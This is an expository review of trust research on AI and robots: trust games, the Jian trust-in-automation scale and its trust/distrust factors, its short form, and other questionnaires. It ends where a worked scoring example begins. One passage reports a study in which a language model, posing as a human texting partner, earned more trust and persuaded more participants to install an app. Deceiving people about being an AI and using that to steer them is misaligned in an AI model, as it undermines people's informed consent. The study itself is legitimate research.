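Economists have a standard procedure in which one player can gain by exploiting the other. Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe introduced the trust game in 1995. An investor receives a sum of money, say $10, and decides how much of it to send to a trustee. The experimenter triples whatever the investor sends. The trustee then decides how much of the tripled sum to return and keeps the rest. If the investor sends *s* dollars and the trustee returns a share *r* of the tripled sum, the investor ends with

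10 − *s* + 3*sr*

Suppose the investor sends $6, which becomes $18.

| Share returned | Investor ends with | Trustee ends with |
|---|---|---|
| None | $4 | $18 |
| One third | $10 | $12 |
| One half | $13 | $9 |

The investor gains only if the trustee returns more than a third of what they receive. A trustee who cares only about money will return nothing, and an investor who expects this will send nothing. But people typically send about half of their money, according to *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT* (2025).

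The trust game requires almost no skill from the trustee, who only decides whether to share. An investor who loses money therefore does so because of the trustee's choice, not a mistake. The stakes are also real and easy to count. But investors may send money without trusting the trustee, either out of kindness, since the trustee receives three times what they give up, or because they enjoy gambling.

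Two other games can separate these motives. In one, the trustee can't return anything, so whatever the investor sends is a gift. An investor who sends $6 in the ordinary game and $2 in this one is sending only about $4 in the hope of a return. In the other, a lottery with known odds replaces the trustee. If people stake more on the lottery than on a person who offers the same odds, they dislike being betrayed more than they dislike losing by chance.

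An investor can't enrich a machine that has no use for money, and the machine has no reason to keep the money, so it is doubtful whether the investor can be kind to the machine or be betrayed by it. *Trust in Humans and Robots* (Schniter, Shields and Sznycer, 2018) compared three trustees: a person, a robot that gained nothing from the money, and a robot whose earnings went to another person. Both robots copied decisions that people had made as trustees in earlier games.

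Investors sent similar amounts to all three. If kindness were a major reason for sending money, the robot with no human beneficiary should have received less. Schniter and colleagues had predicted equal amounts, partly because investors could also learn from the robots' choices how other people behave. The investors' social emotions, such as gratitude, anger, guilt and pride, differed between the human and robot games, while contentment and frustration did not. The similar amounts are therefore not enough to show that people trust robots as they trust one another. Sending money to a robot that copies past human decisions is close to playing the lottery, and the emotional differences suggest that people did not regard it as an ordinary partner.

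In the second study of *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), 2,400 people in six countries talked to a chatbot and then played a trust game with it for real rewards. The researchers told them that the AI would try to maximise its own points. This instruction restores the conflict of interest, but it also gives anyone who believes it a good reason to send nothing. People who send something may doubt the instruction, or may be playing as they would with a person.

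The researchers also varied how humanlike the chatbot was. The most humanlike version had a name, an informal tone, humanlike delays and a warm manner. Participants rated it about 0.39 points more humanlike than the plainest version on a five-point scale, but it did not increase trust in every country. Designs that encouraged trust in one country could reduce it in another, although Schimmelpfennig and colleagues treat their comparisons of individual countries as exploratory.

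### Attentive partners

A robot's social behaviour can also affect measures that researchers usually take as signs of performance-based trust. Manor, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Trust in HRI*, had 80 students take turns with a robotic dog to search an outdoor area for cubes that would help them solve a code. The dog was either good or bad at finding useful cubes, and either attentive or inattentive. The attentive dog followed participants as they searched, danced when they succeeded and lowered its head when they failed. The inattentive dog waited where it was.

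Each participant then solved nine visual puzzles, and the dog recommended an answer to each one first. The dog was wrong on five of the harder puzzles, and the researchers counted how often participants chose the same wrong answer. When the dog had been bad at the search, people followed its wrong answers more often if it had been attentive (*p* = .05). When it had been good at the search, attentiveness made no significant difference. Participants' ratings of the dog's reliability and ability showed the same pattern more clearly.

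Manor and colleagues conclude that attentiveness can compensate for incompetence, which slightly overstates their result. They found no significant difference between the attentive but incompetent dog and the competent ones, but with about 20 people in each group, this doesn't show that people trusted them equally. Participants also got no feedback on the puzzles, so they did not knowingly follow wrong answers. They knew only that the dog had done badly at the search and was still learning.

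The interviews suggest two explanations. One participant judged the dog's ability from its social behaviour, saying, "It sensed me, it shows how sophisticated it is". Another trusted the dog because "it made me feel that I could count on it", which sounds more like relation-based trust. Some participants may also have been reluctant to contradict a dog that had danced for them. Asking participants to estimate how many puzzles the dog would get right would help separate these explanations, since someone who is only being polite has no reason to give a high estimate.

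The influence may not run in both directions. In an earlier experiment with 30 students, Manor, Parush and Erel (*Trust Interplay*) varied how well a robot resembling a desk lamp solved puzzles. Seven of the ten students who saw it get everything right said they would trust its answer to a difficult task, compared with one of the ten who saw it get most answers wrong. But only one of the 30 said they would trust it to be there for them when needed. The groups were small, and people may be unlikely to expect emotional support from a robot that looks like a desk lamp, however well it performs.

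*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) had 22 people exchange text messages for a week with two partners, a person and a language model. Participants believed both were human, and rated each on questionnaires about trust between people. The language model scored significantly higher on emotional trust (*p* = .004), felt connection (*p* = .020) and overall trust (*p* = .007). It also scored higher on reliability, but not significantly (*p* = .076). The study did not test the difference between these effects, so it doesn't establish that the model's advantage was larger for emotional trust than for perceived reliability.

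On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless phone app. The language model persuaded 46 percent and the human partners 18 percent, or roughly ten people and four people. Installing an app at an acquaintance's request does expose someone to betrayal, but some participants may have just preferred the language model's productivity app to the human partners' puzzle game. Others may have complied out of politeness, or because they assumed that nothing in a university study could harm their phones. Alternating the apps between the two partners would control for app preference. The study would still measure trust in a partner that participants believed was human, and they might have trusted the language model much less if they had known what it was.

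## The Trust in Automation Scale of Jian, Bisantz and Drury

People's behavior toward a robot or chatbot rarely shows their reasons on its own, so most researchers also ask people about their trust. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025) cite an estimate that 89 percent of publications measure trust in AI with questionnaires. They report that researchers use one 12-item questionnaire far more often than any other. It goes by several names, including the Trust in Automation Scale (TIAS) and the Checklist for Trust between People and Automation. Most researchers cite a 2000 journal article by Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury, but the scale first appeared in a report for the US Air Force.

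Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998), in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, wanted to base a questionnaire on evidence about what people mean by trust. Earlier questionnaires were based on their makers' theories and on the assumption that distrust is the opposite of trust. Drury had reason to doubt such assumptions because he had helped develop a questionnaire about sitting, and that research had found that comfort and discomfort depend on different things. The trust project copied the method of the sitting research.

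### From 138 words to 12 items

The work began with seven graduate students of linguistics or English, who wrote down what they understood by trust and distrust. They then judged whether each of 138 words from dictionaries, thesauri and earlier questionnaires was positively related, negatively related or unrelated to trust. The researchers added 38 words from the students' descriptions and dropped 60 that most of the students thought irrelevant or that the students disagreed about. They reported that 96 words remained, but 138 + 38 − 60 is 116. Twenty duplicates among the added words would explain the difference, though the researchers mention none. Their full list has about 100 words that were not dropped, so 96 is probably close to the number used. They kept "familiarity" because earlier questionnaires had included it, although the students had rated it as unrelated to trust.

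Next, 120 people rated how closely each word was related to trust or distrust, on a seven-point scale from negatively to positively related. Each of six groups considered either trust or distrust, with people, automated systems or no particular context in mind. The five words most related to trust in automated systems were "trustworthy", "loyalty", "reliability", "honor" and "familiarity". For trust between people, "honesty" and "integrity" replaced "honor" and "familiarity". Jian and colleagues concluded from overlaps like this that people understand trust in much the same way in all three contexts.

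In the last experiment, 30 people compared the 15 words most positively related to trust and the 15 most negatively related. Thirty words make 435 pairs, and each person rated the similarity of every pair from 1 ("totally different") to 7 ("almost the same"). Only ten of the 30 compared the words as terms related to trust between people and automated systems. One of the pairs they rated was "love" and "sneaky". Jian and colleagues considered ten people enough because the average ratings had almost stopped changing as more people were added. Judging by their figures, the tenth person moved the average rating of a typical pair by only about 0.09 points. But each person's rating counts for only a tenth of an average of ten, so the tenth person's ratings typically differed from the average of the other nine by almost 0.9 points.

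The researchers then used cluster analysis, which groups the words that people rate as most similar and merges those groups step by step into a tree. One main branch contained trust words and the other contained distrust words. The researchers cut the tree at a level that gave about as many groups as an earlier factor analysis had suggested, and wrote one statement for each of the 12 groups. "The system is deceptive" represents seven words, including "lie", "betray" and "phony", while "I am familiar with the system" represents only "familiarity". "The system is reliable" seems to be purely about performance, but its origins are partly relational, because its group contains "honesty", "promise", "friendship" and "love" as well as "reliability" and "trustworthy".

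According to George Mason University's database of scales for human-robot interaction, the 12 groups seem to match the tree for trust between people rather than the one for automation. The labels of these two trees are most likely swapped in the report, since its written description of the automation groups, which pairs "fidelity" with "loyalty", fits the tree labelled as human. If the labels are correct, the scale for machines is based on ten people's idea of trust between humans.

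A more serious gap is that the experiments tested only words, and no participant used the 12 finished items to rate a machine. The George Mason database scores the scale's development at 46 percent (6 of 13 criteria) because the original paper doesn't define trust and reports no test of reliability or validity. Jian and colleagues called the scale "proposed" and suggested validating it by making an automated system worse and checking that people both used it less and gave it lower ratings.

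### The correlation of −0.95

To test whether trust and distrust are opposites, Jian and colleagues compared each word's average rating from people who considered trust with its average rating from people who considered distrust. The two sets of ratings correlated at −0.95 for automated systems, −0.95 for trust between people and −0.96 for trust in general. In each case, one set accounts for about 90 percent of the variation in the other. The researchers concluded that trust and distrust are two ends of one dimension, so a questionnaire doesn't need to measure them separately.

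However, this correlation concerns the meanings of words. No participant rated words for both trust and distrust, and none rated a machine. A similar study of love and hate would probably also find a strong negative correlation, because words such as "cherish" and "despise" would score high on one and low on the other, even though a person can love and hate the same brother. Averaging ratings across participants also tends to strengthen a correlation, since individual disagreements cancel out. To learn whether someone can trust and distrust the same machine, researchers need to correlate people's answers about machines they have seen or used.

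### Scoring the scale

Respondents rate each item from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). The first five items express distrust and the other seven express trust. The 1998 report doesn't include a scoring rule, but if trust and distrust are opposites, it makes sense to reverse the scores on the five distrust items and average all 12. Here is an invented example of a programmer's answers about a coding agent.

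| Item | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Deceptive | 5 | 3 |
| 2. Underhanded | 3 | 5 |
| 3. Suspicious of its intent or actions | 5 | 3 |
| 4. Wary of it | 6 | 2 |
| 5. Harmful outcome | 2 | 6 |
| 6. Confident in it | 5 | 5 |
| 7. Provides security | 4 | 4 |
| 8. Has integrity | 3 | 3 |
| 9. Dependable | 6 | 6 |
| 10. Reliable | 6 | 6 |
| 11. Can trust it | 5 | 5 |
| 12. Familiar with it | 7 | 7 |

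The scores add up to 55, so the programmer's trust score is 55 / 12, or 4.58, slightly above the midpoint of 4. Some researchers instead leave the distrust items unreversed and report two averages. The programmer would then score 5.14 for trust and 4.2 for distrust, which suggests that the programmer finds the agent useful but still monitors it.

The single score can hide larger differences. Someone who has never used the agent and has no reason to trust or distrust it might answer 1 to every item and score 3.5. Someone with strong reasons for both might answer 7 to every item and score 4.5. Both appear to have moderate trust.

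The familiarity item is also a problem because it can raise the trust score of a bad system. A user who works with such a system for a month becomes more familiar with it, and moving from 1 to 7 on this item alone raises the average by half a point.

### Two factors instead of one

Ten years after the Air Force report, Spain, Bustamante and Bliss tested the finished statements. Wright, Fiore and colleagues (2024) report in *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors* that 60 students did a monitoring task with an automated aid and completed the scale after each of three trials. Spain and colleagues compared models with one factor, two unrelated factors and two related factors. The model with related trust and distrust factors fitted best. Perrig and colleagues later found the same structure with an AI system that estimated property values, but all their participants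 saw a system that behaved well, so they couldn't test the scale on one that behaved badly.

Scharowski and colleagues ran a much larger test, in which 1,485 people each watched two videos, one of an automated car and one of a chatbot. Each person saw one trustworthy system and one untrustworthy one. The untrustworthy car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing. The untrustworthy chatbot got basic facts wrong, for example by claiming that 50 is bigger than 5,000.

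Scharowski and colleagues found that a single factor fitted the answers poorly and that two factors fitted better but still imperfectly. The comparative fit index, which should be at least 0.95, was 0.887 for one factor and 0.952 for two. The root mean square error of approximation, which should be below 0.06, fell only from 0.157 to 0.103. The trust and distrust scores correlated strongly, at −0.70, but this is well short of −0.95. Random error in the answers doesn't explain the gap, since the usual correction, using the alphas of 0.94 and 0.88, brings the correlation only to about −0.77.

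Wright and colleagues pooled six studies in which people worked with an autonomous agent to find targets while supervising a vehicle. They analysed 503 completed questionnaires, then repeated the analysis with one questionnaire from each of 91 participants to check that a few people with many responses hadn't driven the result. Both analyses produced two factors. With the distrust items reversed, the factors correlated at 0.56 in the larger set and 0.69 in the smaller one. The familiarity item fitted worst, and Wright and colleagues suggest rewording or removing it.

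Their data cleaning may have affected these correlations. They removed questionnaires as contradictory if at least three of the five distrust answers matched at least four of the seven trust answers. This excludes careless respondents, but also people who really have both high trust and high distrust, or very little of either. Such people should exist if trust and distrust can vary separately.

Wright and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment to see whether separate trust and distrust scores are more informative than a single score. Twenty people worked with an agent in four conditions. In one, the agent showed its reasoning and what it had learned from the participant. In another, the participant had to fill in missing parts of the reasoning. The single score was significantly lower in the second of these (*p* < .01). With separate scores, average trust fell from 5.16 to 4.50, which was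 only marginally significant (*p* < .06), and average distrust rose from 2.14 to 2.55, which was not significant.

The researchers consider the separate scores more informative because trust and distrust changed differently across the conditions (an interaction). But if distrust is the opposite of trust, one should rise when the other falls, and unreversed scores will produce this kind of interaction. The result is therefore compatible with a single dimension. The researchers also found that in all four conditions the trust items correlated significantly with how reliable people thought the agent was, while the distrust items did so in only one. This evidence is more relevant, but 20 people are too few to show that the two sets of correlations differ.

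### Distrust or negative wording

Many researchers take the second factor as evidence that distrust is a separate attitude. Scharowski and colleagues draw on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who thought that trust and distrust both help people cope with uncertainty. Trust lets people put bad outcomes out of mind and take a risk, while distrust makes them concentrate on bad outcomes and protect themselves. Someone who has often used a chatbot may have good reason to trust it to write poems and distrust it to find scientific papers. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) also cites research outside AI that supports the distinction. In some studies, trust and distrust coexisted as distinct attitudes among users of online banks and shops, and in one, different features of a website affected each.

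The poetry example gives only limited support for treating trust and distrust as separate dimensions, because the user trusts the chatbot with one task and distrusts it with another. In Law and Scheutz's five-place notation, these are two different relations. Even if trust and distrust were opposite ends of one dimension, a user could hold both attitudes to the same chatbot about different tasks. Stronger evidence would come from people who both trusted and distrusted the chatbot with the same task.

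The other explanation is that the negatively worded items group together because of their wording. Some respondents misread such items, and some tend to agree with any statement in a questionnaire. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge that wording has produced false factors in questionnaires about usability and the look of websites, but they argue that trust is different because a theory supports the distinction. That theory is a reason to look for two factors, but the second factor in the data could still come from the wording.

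Scharowski and colleagues also asked participants about their feelings during the videos, and the correlations with the two scores were as follows.

| | Trust | Distrust |
|---|---|---|
| Positive feelings | 0.41 | −0.17 |
| Negative feelings | −0.32 | 0.46 |

Trust is more closely tied to positive feelings and distrust to negative ones, as Luhmann's account would suggest. If distrust were simply trust reversed, the two numbers in each row should be the same size with opposite signs. But a habit of choosing high numbers could also produce the difference in size. People with this habit score higher on everything, which pushes all four correlations upwards, making the positive ones larger and bringing the negative ones closer to zero.

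The average scores give some support to the idea that trust and distrust form a single dimension. Trust was 2.57 points lower for the bad chatbot than for the good one, and distrust was 2.50 points higher. For the cars, the differences were 2.04 and 2.05. If trust and distrust have different causes, it should be possible to change one much more than the other, but these videos changed both by about the same amount. However, the videos were not designed to separate the two attitudes, since each system was either thoroughly good or thoroughly bad.

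A third possibility is that the factors reflect the content of the items. Most of the distrust items concern deceit, suspicion or harm, while several of the trust items concern performance, so the second factor could be a judgement of the system's honesty. The item "The system has integrity" counts against this, because it groups with the trust items in all of these analyses. But respondents may read "integrity" as soundness, as in the integrity of a bridge, in which case their ratings would reveal little about how honest they think the system is.

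Researchers could test whether the factors come from wording or content by writing every item in both a positive and a negative form. If "The system is unreliable" loaded on the same factor as "The system is deceptive", and "The system is honest" on the same factor as "The system is reliable", the factors would come from wording. If the two items about honesty loaded on one factor and the two about reliability on another, the factors would come from content. Until someone does this, the evidence shows that a single total leaves out something about how people answer, but not what it leaves out.

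Scharowski and colleagues recommend averaging the five distrust items into one score and the seven trust items into another. They strongly advise against reversing the distrust items or combining all 12 items into a single total. Separate scores are sensible because anyone can still combine them later. But the advice against a single total is too strong if the second factor comes from the items' wording, because averaging positive and negative items would then usefully cancel out some of people's tendency to agree.

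### Bias and altered items

Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’*, tested whether the scale itself influences people's answers and found that it skews them towards positive ratings. They also found at least 100 reports that had used the scale unaltered. This bias makes it risky to conclude from an average of 4.6 that people trust a system. It matters less when comparing two versions of a system, provided it affects both equally.

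Many other researchers alter the scale. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications modify the trust questionnaires they use, for example by replacing "system" with "artificial intelligence", and that few check whether the new version still works. Scharowski and colleagues made a similar change but tested the result. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), which examines how researchers have used and changed this scale, warns that altering the components of a validated measure can easily invalidate it.

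Even a small change of wording may affect scores, because people judge a technology differently depending on what a researcher calls it. Removing an item can also change a person's score when their trust has not changed. The programmer in the example above scores 4.58 with all 12 items and 4.36 without the familiarity item. Scores from two studies that both report "the Jian scale" may therefore not be comparable.

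### Varying performance and integrity

Melanie McGrath and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, tested the scale in four studies, reported in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*. Participants in the United States read a description of an AI system, imagined using it, and then answered questions about trust and whether they would follow its recommendations.

The first study had 270 participants and varied the system's performance. Each participant read about a self-driving car, a medical diagnosis app or a virtual assistant that helps people choose a phone plan. The poorly performing assistant had recommended a plan with bad reception and too little data, and the user was stuck with it for six months. The assistant that performed well had recommended a plan that suited the user.

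The second study varied integrity, with another 270 participants and an airline booking app instead of the medical one. The bad assistant had listed the plans of paying companies first without telling the user, who chose the top one and paid more than necessary. The good assistant had ranked plans by quality alone. The table shows average TIAS scores and Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of scores).

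| What varied | System | Low | High | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Self-driving car | 2.95 | 4.55 | 1.6 |
| Performance | Phone plan assistant | 3.38 | 5.03 | 1.9 |
| Performance | Medical app | 2.66 | 4.66 | 1.9 |
| Integrity | Self-driving car | 3.03 | 4.78 | 1.6 |
| Integrity | Phone plan assistant | 2.83 | 5.09 | 2.5 |
| Integrity | Airline booking app | 3.18 | 4.83 | 1.5 |

Psychologists usually call a *d* of 0.8 large, so all of these effects are very large. The scale clearly responds to both performance and integrity. However, the descriptions were blunt, so these results don't show that the scale would detect the subtler differences between two real products.

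McGrath and colleagues expected people with a general tendency to trust machines to give higher scores. In the first study, this held consistently only among people who had read about a system that performed well, with correlations from 0.41 to 0.67. In the second, the correlations across all participants were 0.24 to 0.37. One explanation they offer is that some people expect machines to be perfect and react strongly when one fails. A general tendency to trust other people was mostly unrelated to the scores. This is useful because theories of trust in automation often include a "propensity to trust" without specifying whether it concerns people or machines.

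TIAS scores also predicted people's intentions to follow the system. The researchers first predicted intentions from age, gender, education, the two general tendencies to trust, and whether the system in the description was good or bad. In the first study, these explained between 35 and 64 percent of the variation in intentions, depending on the system. Adding the TIAS score raised this to between 73 and 88 percent. In the second study, the figures with the TIAS score included were 70 to 80 percent.

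Such high figures partly reflect how similar the questions were. Participants had only read about the product when they rated "I can trust the system" and, shortly afterwards, "I would follow the system's recommendation". Someone who wanted to be consistent would give similar answers to both. Intentions also differ from behaviour, as McGrath and colleagues point out.

Their analysis again found two factors, and the item about being wary was related to both. They say reverse scoring may have caused this, but treat the 12 items as one scale because its alpha is high. A high alpha is weak evidence for a single factor.

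### The three-item short form

Answering 12 questions interrupts a task, so researchers usually give the TIAS only at the end. They need a shorter scale to follow how trust changes during the task. McGrath and colleagues used their first two studies to find the items that correlated best with the rest of the scale and with intentions. They chose the items about being confident in the AI assistant, finding it reliable and being able to trust it, and called the result the Short Trust in Automation Scale (S-TIAS). Its score is the average of the three answers, so the programmer in the earlier example would get (5 + 6 + 5) / 3, or 5.33. This is higher than the full score of 4.58, mainly because the short form leaves out the programmer's suspicions.

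Of the items considered for selection, familiarity had the weakest correlation with the rest of the scale, at 0.33 to 0.39. The integrity item correlated more strongly, at 0.63 to 0.78, but this was still too low for it to be included.

Two further studies, with 182 and 180 participants, used the phone plan assistant to compare the short and full scales. In each study, half of the participants answered the TIAS and half answered the S-TIAS.

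| What varied | Scale | Low | High | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | TIAS | 3.45 | 5.05 | 1.6 |
| Performance | S-TIAS | 2.66 | 5.22 | 2.1 |
| Integrity | TIAS | 3.19 | 4.79 | 1.8 |
| Integrity | S-TIAS | 2.92 | 5.30 | 1.9 |

The short form (S-TIAS) separated good from bad assistants at least as well as the full scale (TIAS). It also predicted intentions well. Models with all the other predictors included explained 85 and 88 percent of the variation using the S-TIAS, compared with 80 and 76 percent using the TIAS.

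None of the three items mentions honesty, fairness or integrity, yet the S-TIAS score fell by 2.38 points when the assistant secretly favoured its sponsors. Adding the S-TIAS to that study's model reduced the direct effect of the assistant's integrity on people's intentions to follow its advice from 0.68 to 0.03 in standardised units, so the three items accounted for nearly all of that effect.

McGrath and colleagues suggest that the lack of an integrity item means people's trust in AI is based primarily on performance. But the items "I can trust the AI assistant" and "I am confident in the AI assistant" aren't specific to performance. Someone who learns that an adviser on phone plans takes secret payments will lose confidence in its advice, however much it knows. The method used to select items also favours general ones like these, because they correlate with everything else on the scale.

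The sponsorship story adds to the difficulty because the dishonest assistant also gave bad advice. Its user paid too much, so a participant could reasonably call it unreliable without considering its honesty. A clearer test would describe an assistant that hides its sponsorship but still recommends the best plan. If S-TIAS scores still fell, the dishonesty would be the cause.

A low S-TIAS score therefore shows that people have lost trust but not which kind. Participants gave the incompetent assistant an average of 2.66 and the dishonest one 2.92, and a researcher could not tell from these numbers alone which was which. A developer would need to know, because incompetence might call for better recommendations and dishonesty for ending or disclosing the sponsorship. The short form is best suited to tracking a user's overall trust through a long session, with separate questions about honesty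 if the score drops.

The full scale includes items about deceit and integrity, but averaging them with the rest hides whether performance-based or relation-based trust has changed. Reporting separate trust and distrust scores doesn't solve this, because the integrity item is part of the trust score and the deception item is part of the distrust score. Researchers could look at single items to see whether poor performance mainly lowers "reliable" while dishonesty mainly raises "deceptive", but McGrath and colleagues report only overall scores for each condition. The scale responds when a system behaves dishonestly, so the studies of relation-based trust that Law and Scheutz found using it may well have detected changes in that kind of trust, but total scores could not distinguish these from changes in performance-based trust.

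## Other questionnaires for automation and robots

To find out which kind of trust has changed, a researcher needs a questionnaire that scores the two kinds separately. Razin and Feigh (2023), in *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model*, reviewed 173 experiments on trust in machines and found 62 different questionnaires. In a third of the experiments, the researchers had written their own, often borrowing items from older ones. About a quarter of the 62 had no reported test of reliability or validity.

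### Muir's questionnaire

Muir published the first questionnaire about trust in machines in 1987. She drew on theories of trust between people, including research on couples. In that research, people first find their partner predictable, then dependable, and finally have faith that the partner will keep caring for them whatever happens. Muir kept the three terms but changed faith from a relation-based idea to a performance-based one, meaning confidence that the machine will cope with situations it hasn't encountered yet.

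People answer the questionnaire's nine questions after using the machine. They rate how well they can predict its behaviour, how much they can count on it to do its job, and how much they trust it overall. Razin and Feigh cite a study in which the ratings correlated more strongly with the system's error rate than with uncertainty, as one would expect of a measure of performance-based trust.

Because this questionnaire is short, researchers have often used it for repeated ratings during a task, as Chen and colleagues did with their table-clearing robot. But Razin and Feigh no longer recommend it. Few researchers have tested its reliability or validity, and the early experiments had only 6 to 12 participants each. One later study also found it rather insensitive to changes in trust during an interaction, the main thing researchers want it to measure.

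They suggest Merritt's six-item scale instead, which builds on Muir's and has an alpha of about 0.9. Its items are very general, such as "I trust the [technology]". Korpan (2024), in *Towards a Participatory and Social Justice-Oriented Measure of Human-Robot Trust*, objects that Merritt wrote the items from her own expertise and showed only that they measure something different from liking machines or tending to trust them. The scale may be enough for a quick rating of overall trust.

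### The Human-Computer Trust scale and Chancey's version

Madsen and Gregor's Human-Computer Trust scale (HCT), from 2000, has 25 items about computer systems that help people make decisions. It divides trust into cognition-based and affect-based parts, much as McAllister did for trust between colleagues. Most of the examples below come from a version about robots.

| Subscale | Part | Example |
|---|---|---|
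| Perceived reliability | Cognition | "The robot performs reliably." |
| Perceived technical competence | Cognition | "The robot uses appropriate methods to reach decisions." |
| Perceived understandability | Cognition | "It is easy to follow what the robot does." |
| Faith | Affect | Feeling certain that the robot will solve a difficult problem, even with no reason to expect it |
| Personal attachment | Affect | Feeling a sense of loss if the system were no longer available |

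Researchers average or add up the answers within each subscale. Faith and personal attachment cover more than a judgement of the system's record, but neither measures relation-based trust in the sense of believing that a system is sincere. The faith item is still about solving problems, though unlike the reliability items it is about confidence without evidence. People can be attached to a machine, such as an old typewriter, without thinking it honest. Razin and Feigh class personal attachment as an emotional response that may lead to trust, and faith as trust in general.

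Madsen and Gregor reported that the affective part was the stronger of the two, but gave no figures. This surprised researchers, who had studied little except reliability. The evidence for the five subscales is weak. The study had only 75 respondents, or three per item, and factor analysis produced five groups of items that did not match the five planned. Reliability and technical competence were the weakest, with only two distinct items each. Dolgov and Kaltenbach tested the scale again in 2017 and found four factors instead of five, each with an alpha above 0.8.

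*Do Mistakes Matter?* (Wald, Puthuveetil and Erickson, 2024) used seven of the items to study a feeding robot and a bathing robot, which wiped shaving cream off people's legs. The robots worked properly for three trials and then began making mistakes the researchers had planned, such as tilting the spoon so that food fell on the participant. Among ten younger adults, trust in the feeding robot fell and stayed down, while trust in the bathing robot recovered although the mistakes continued. Nine older adults, who tried only the feeding robot, showed no significant change. In interviews they were more likely to talk about cost, ethics or whether people would accept such a robot. Nine people are too few to show that the mistakes made no difference to them, but the interviews suggest that the items may not have measured what these participants cared about.

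Wald and colleagues dropped the attachment subscale and kept a single faith item, so their version measures mostly performance-based trust. They also seem to have swapped two subscale labels, because they list "It is easy to follow what the robot does" under technical competence and the item about appropriate methods under understandability. Anyone comparing these subscales with another study's should first check which items each one contains.

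Chancey regrouped HCT items under Lee and See's three headings of performance, process and purpose. *A Mental Model Based Framework of Trust* (Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) explains why process and purpose matter. An AI agent may reach the right goal in a way that makes no sense to the user, or may pursue goals the user doesn't share, and a measure of reliability would miss both problems. Suppose a coding agent's program passes every test, but the programmer can't follow how it works and suspects that the agent writes long programs because its maker charges by the word. The programmer should give the agent a high score for performance and low scores for process and purpose.

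Chancey's three subscales were reliable in a test with 88 people, but their validity still needed testing, according to Razin and Feigh. The purpose subscale in particular needs testing because its items come from the HCT, which has none about what a system's makers wanted. It can therefore measure beliefs about purpose only indirectly. Chancey's version is most useful to a researcher who has deliberately varied what one subscale measures, for example by making an agent explain its steps, and wants to see whether only that subscale's score changes.

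### Körber's questionnaire and the makers' intentions

Körber published the Trust in Automation questionnaire in 2018, basing it on Mayer's model of trust at work and Lee and See's version of that model for machines. Respondents rate from 1 to 5 how much they agree with statements about the system's reliability and competence, whether they can understand and predict it, and whether its developers are trustworthy and care about users' well-being. Separate items cover familiarity with similar systems, the general tendency to trust machines, and trust in the system as a whole. The questionnaire has 19 items, though Razin and Feigh count 17. Researchers reverse the scores of negative items, then average each subscale.

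Asking about the developers solves the problem Ryan's objection raised, since someone who thinks that only people can be trustworthy can still answer. It also lets a researcher find users who think well of a company and badly of its product. But a user may be sure that the developers mean well and still doubt a chatbot's account of its own mistakes, and Körber's questionnaire has no subscale for trust in what a system says.

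Körber tested the items on 152 people in two rounds. Razin and Feigh rate the evidence for the questionnaire's reliability and validity as good, a rating they give to only one other of the 12 leading questionnaires. However, the two items about the developers' intentions fell into the same factor as most of the items about understanding the system. People may think that a system they can understand must have considerate developers, or two items may have been too few to form a separate factor. The questionnaire suits a study of a real product before and after use, when participants know who made it. In a laboratory test of an unnamed prototype, they can only guess at the developers' intentions.

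### Asking what the person would do

Lyons and Guznov's Reliance Intention Scale (2019) has ten items, which people rate on a seven-point agreement scale. A typical item is "I would rely on the system without hesitation." Respondents predict their own behaviour instead of describing the machine, so the scale is closer to Mayer's definition of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable than to Lee and See's definition of trust as an attitude. The score is the average of the ten answers, after reversing the scores of any negative items.

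Like delegation, intentions depend on the stakes and the alternatives as well as on trust. Researchers therefore have to specify the task the questions are about, and should use them alongside a trust questionnaire. In the studies that Razin and Feigh pooled, general trust and the intention to use a system had a partial correlation of 0.63, meaning the correlation with other measured factors held constant. This is a strong link, but many people could still trust a system without intending to use it, or the reverse. The scale doesn't distinguish the reasons for relying on a machine, so it doesn't specifically measure either performance-based or relation-based trust.

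### How Schaefer built the TPS-HRI

Schaefer developed the Trust Perception Scale-HRI (TPS-HRI, where HRI stands for human-robot interaction) for her 2013 doctoral thesis. She reviewed more than 700 papers, which contained 86 trust scales, and ran two experiments on how a robot's physical features affect how trustworthy it seems. This work gave her 156 possible items according to Korpan, or 172 according to Razin and Feigh.

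She then shortened the list in three steps. First, 159 undergraduates rated the items on a seven-point scale, and she used a statistical analysis of their answers to cut the list to 73. She then replaced the seven-point scale with percentages. Next, 11 robotics researchers, from universities and from the laboratories of the US Army and Air Force, judged how important each item was to trust, which reduced the list to 42. Finally, she removed two more items after two studies in which students dealt with a simulated robot in a soldier's role. The final 40 items tracked changes in trust over several interactions. Schaefer also selected a 14-item form for researchers who have less time or want to measure trust repeatedly.

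The long form still reflects the scale's military background, with items on telling friend from foe and keeping classified information secure. Korpan doubts that a scale built with students and defence researchers will suit everybody else, and proposes that the people who will live or work with a robot should help write the items and judge which are essential. In one study that came close to this, researchers used a card game to interview older people about robot assistants, and the topics included privacy, control and companionship. A scale made this way would fit its users better, but each community would have its own, so researchers could not compare scores across communities.

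Razin and Feigh object to Schaefer's statistical analysis. Schaefer found four factors, which concern performance, behaviour and communication, the task, and the robot's features. Her method forced these factors to be uncorrelated, although different aspects of trust usually go together. Only three items had loadings above 0.6, and none had a loading above 0.7. A loading of 0.6 means that an item shares 36 percent of its variation with its factor, so most items shared less than that. Separate scores for the four factors would rest on weak evidence, and researchers normally report one overall score.

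### A worked score

Every item completes a question that begins "What percentage of the time will this robot...". The respondent chooses an answer from 0 to 100 in steps of 10. The researcher reverse-scores items that describe a fault by subtracting those answers from 100, then averages all the items to get the trust score. The following invented example uses the 14-item form and shows a nurse's answers about a robot that carries supplies around a hospital.

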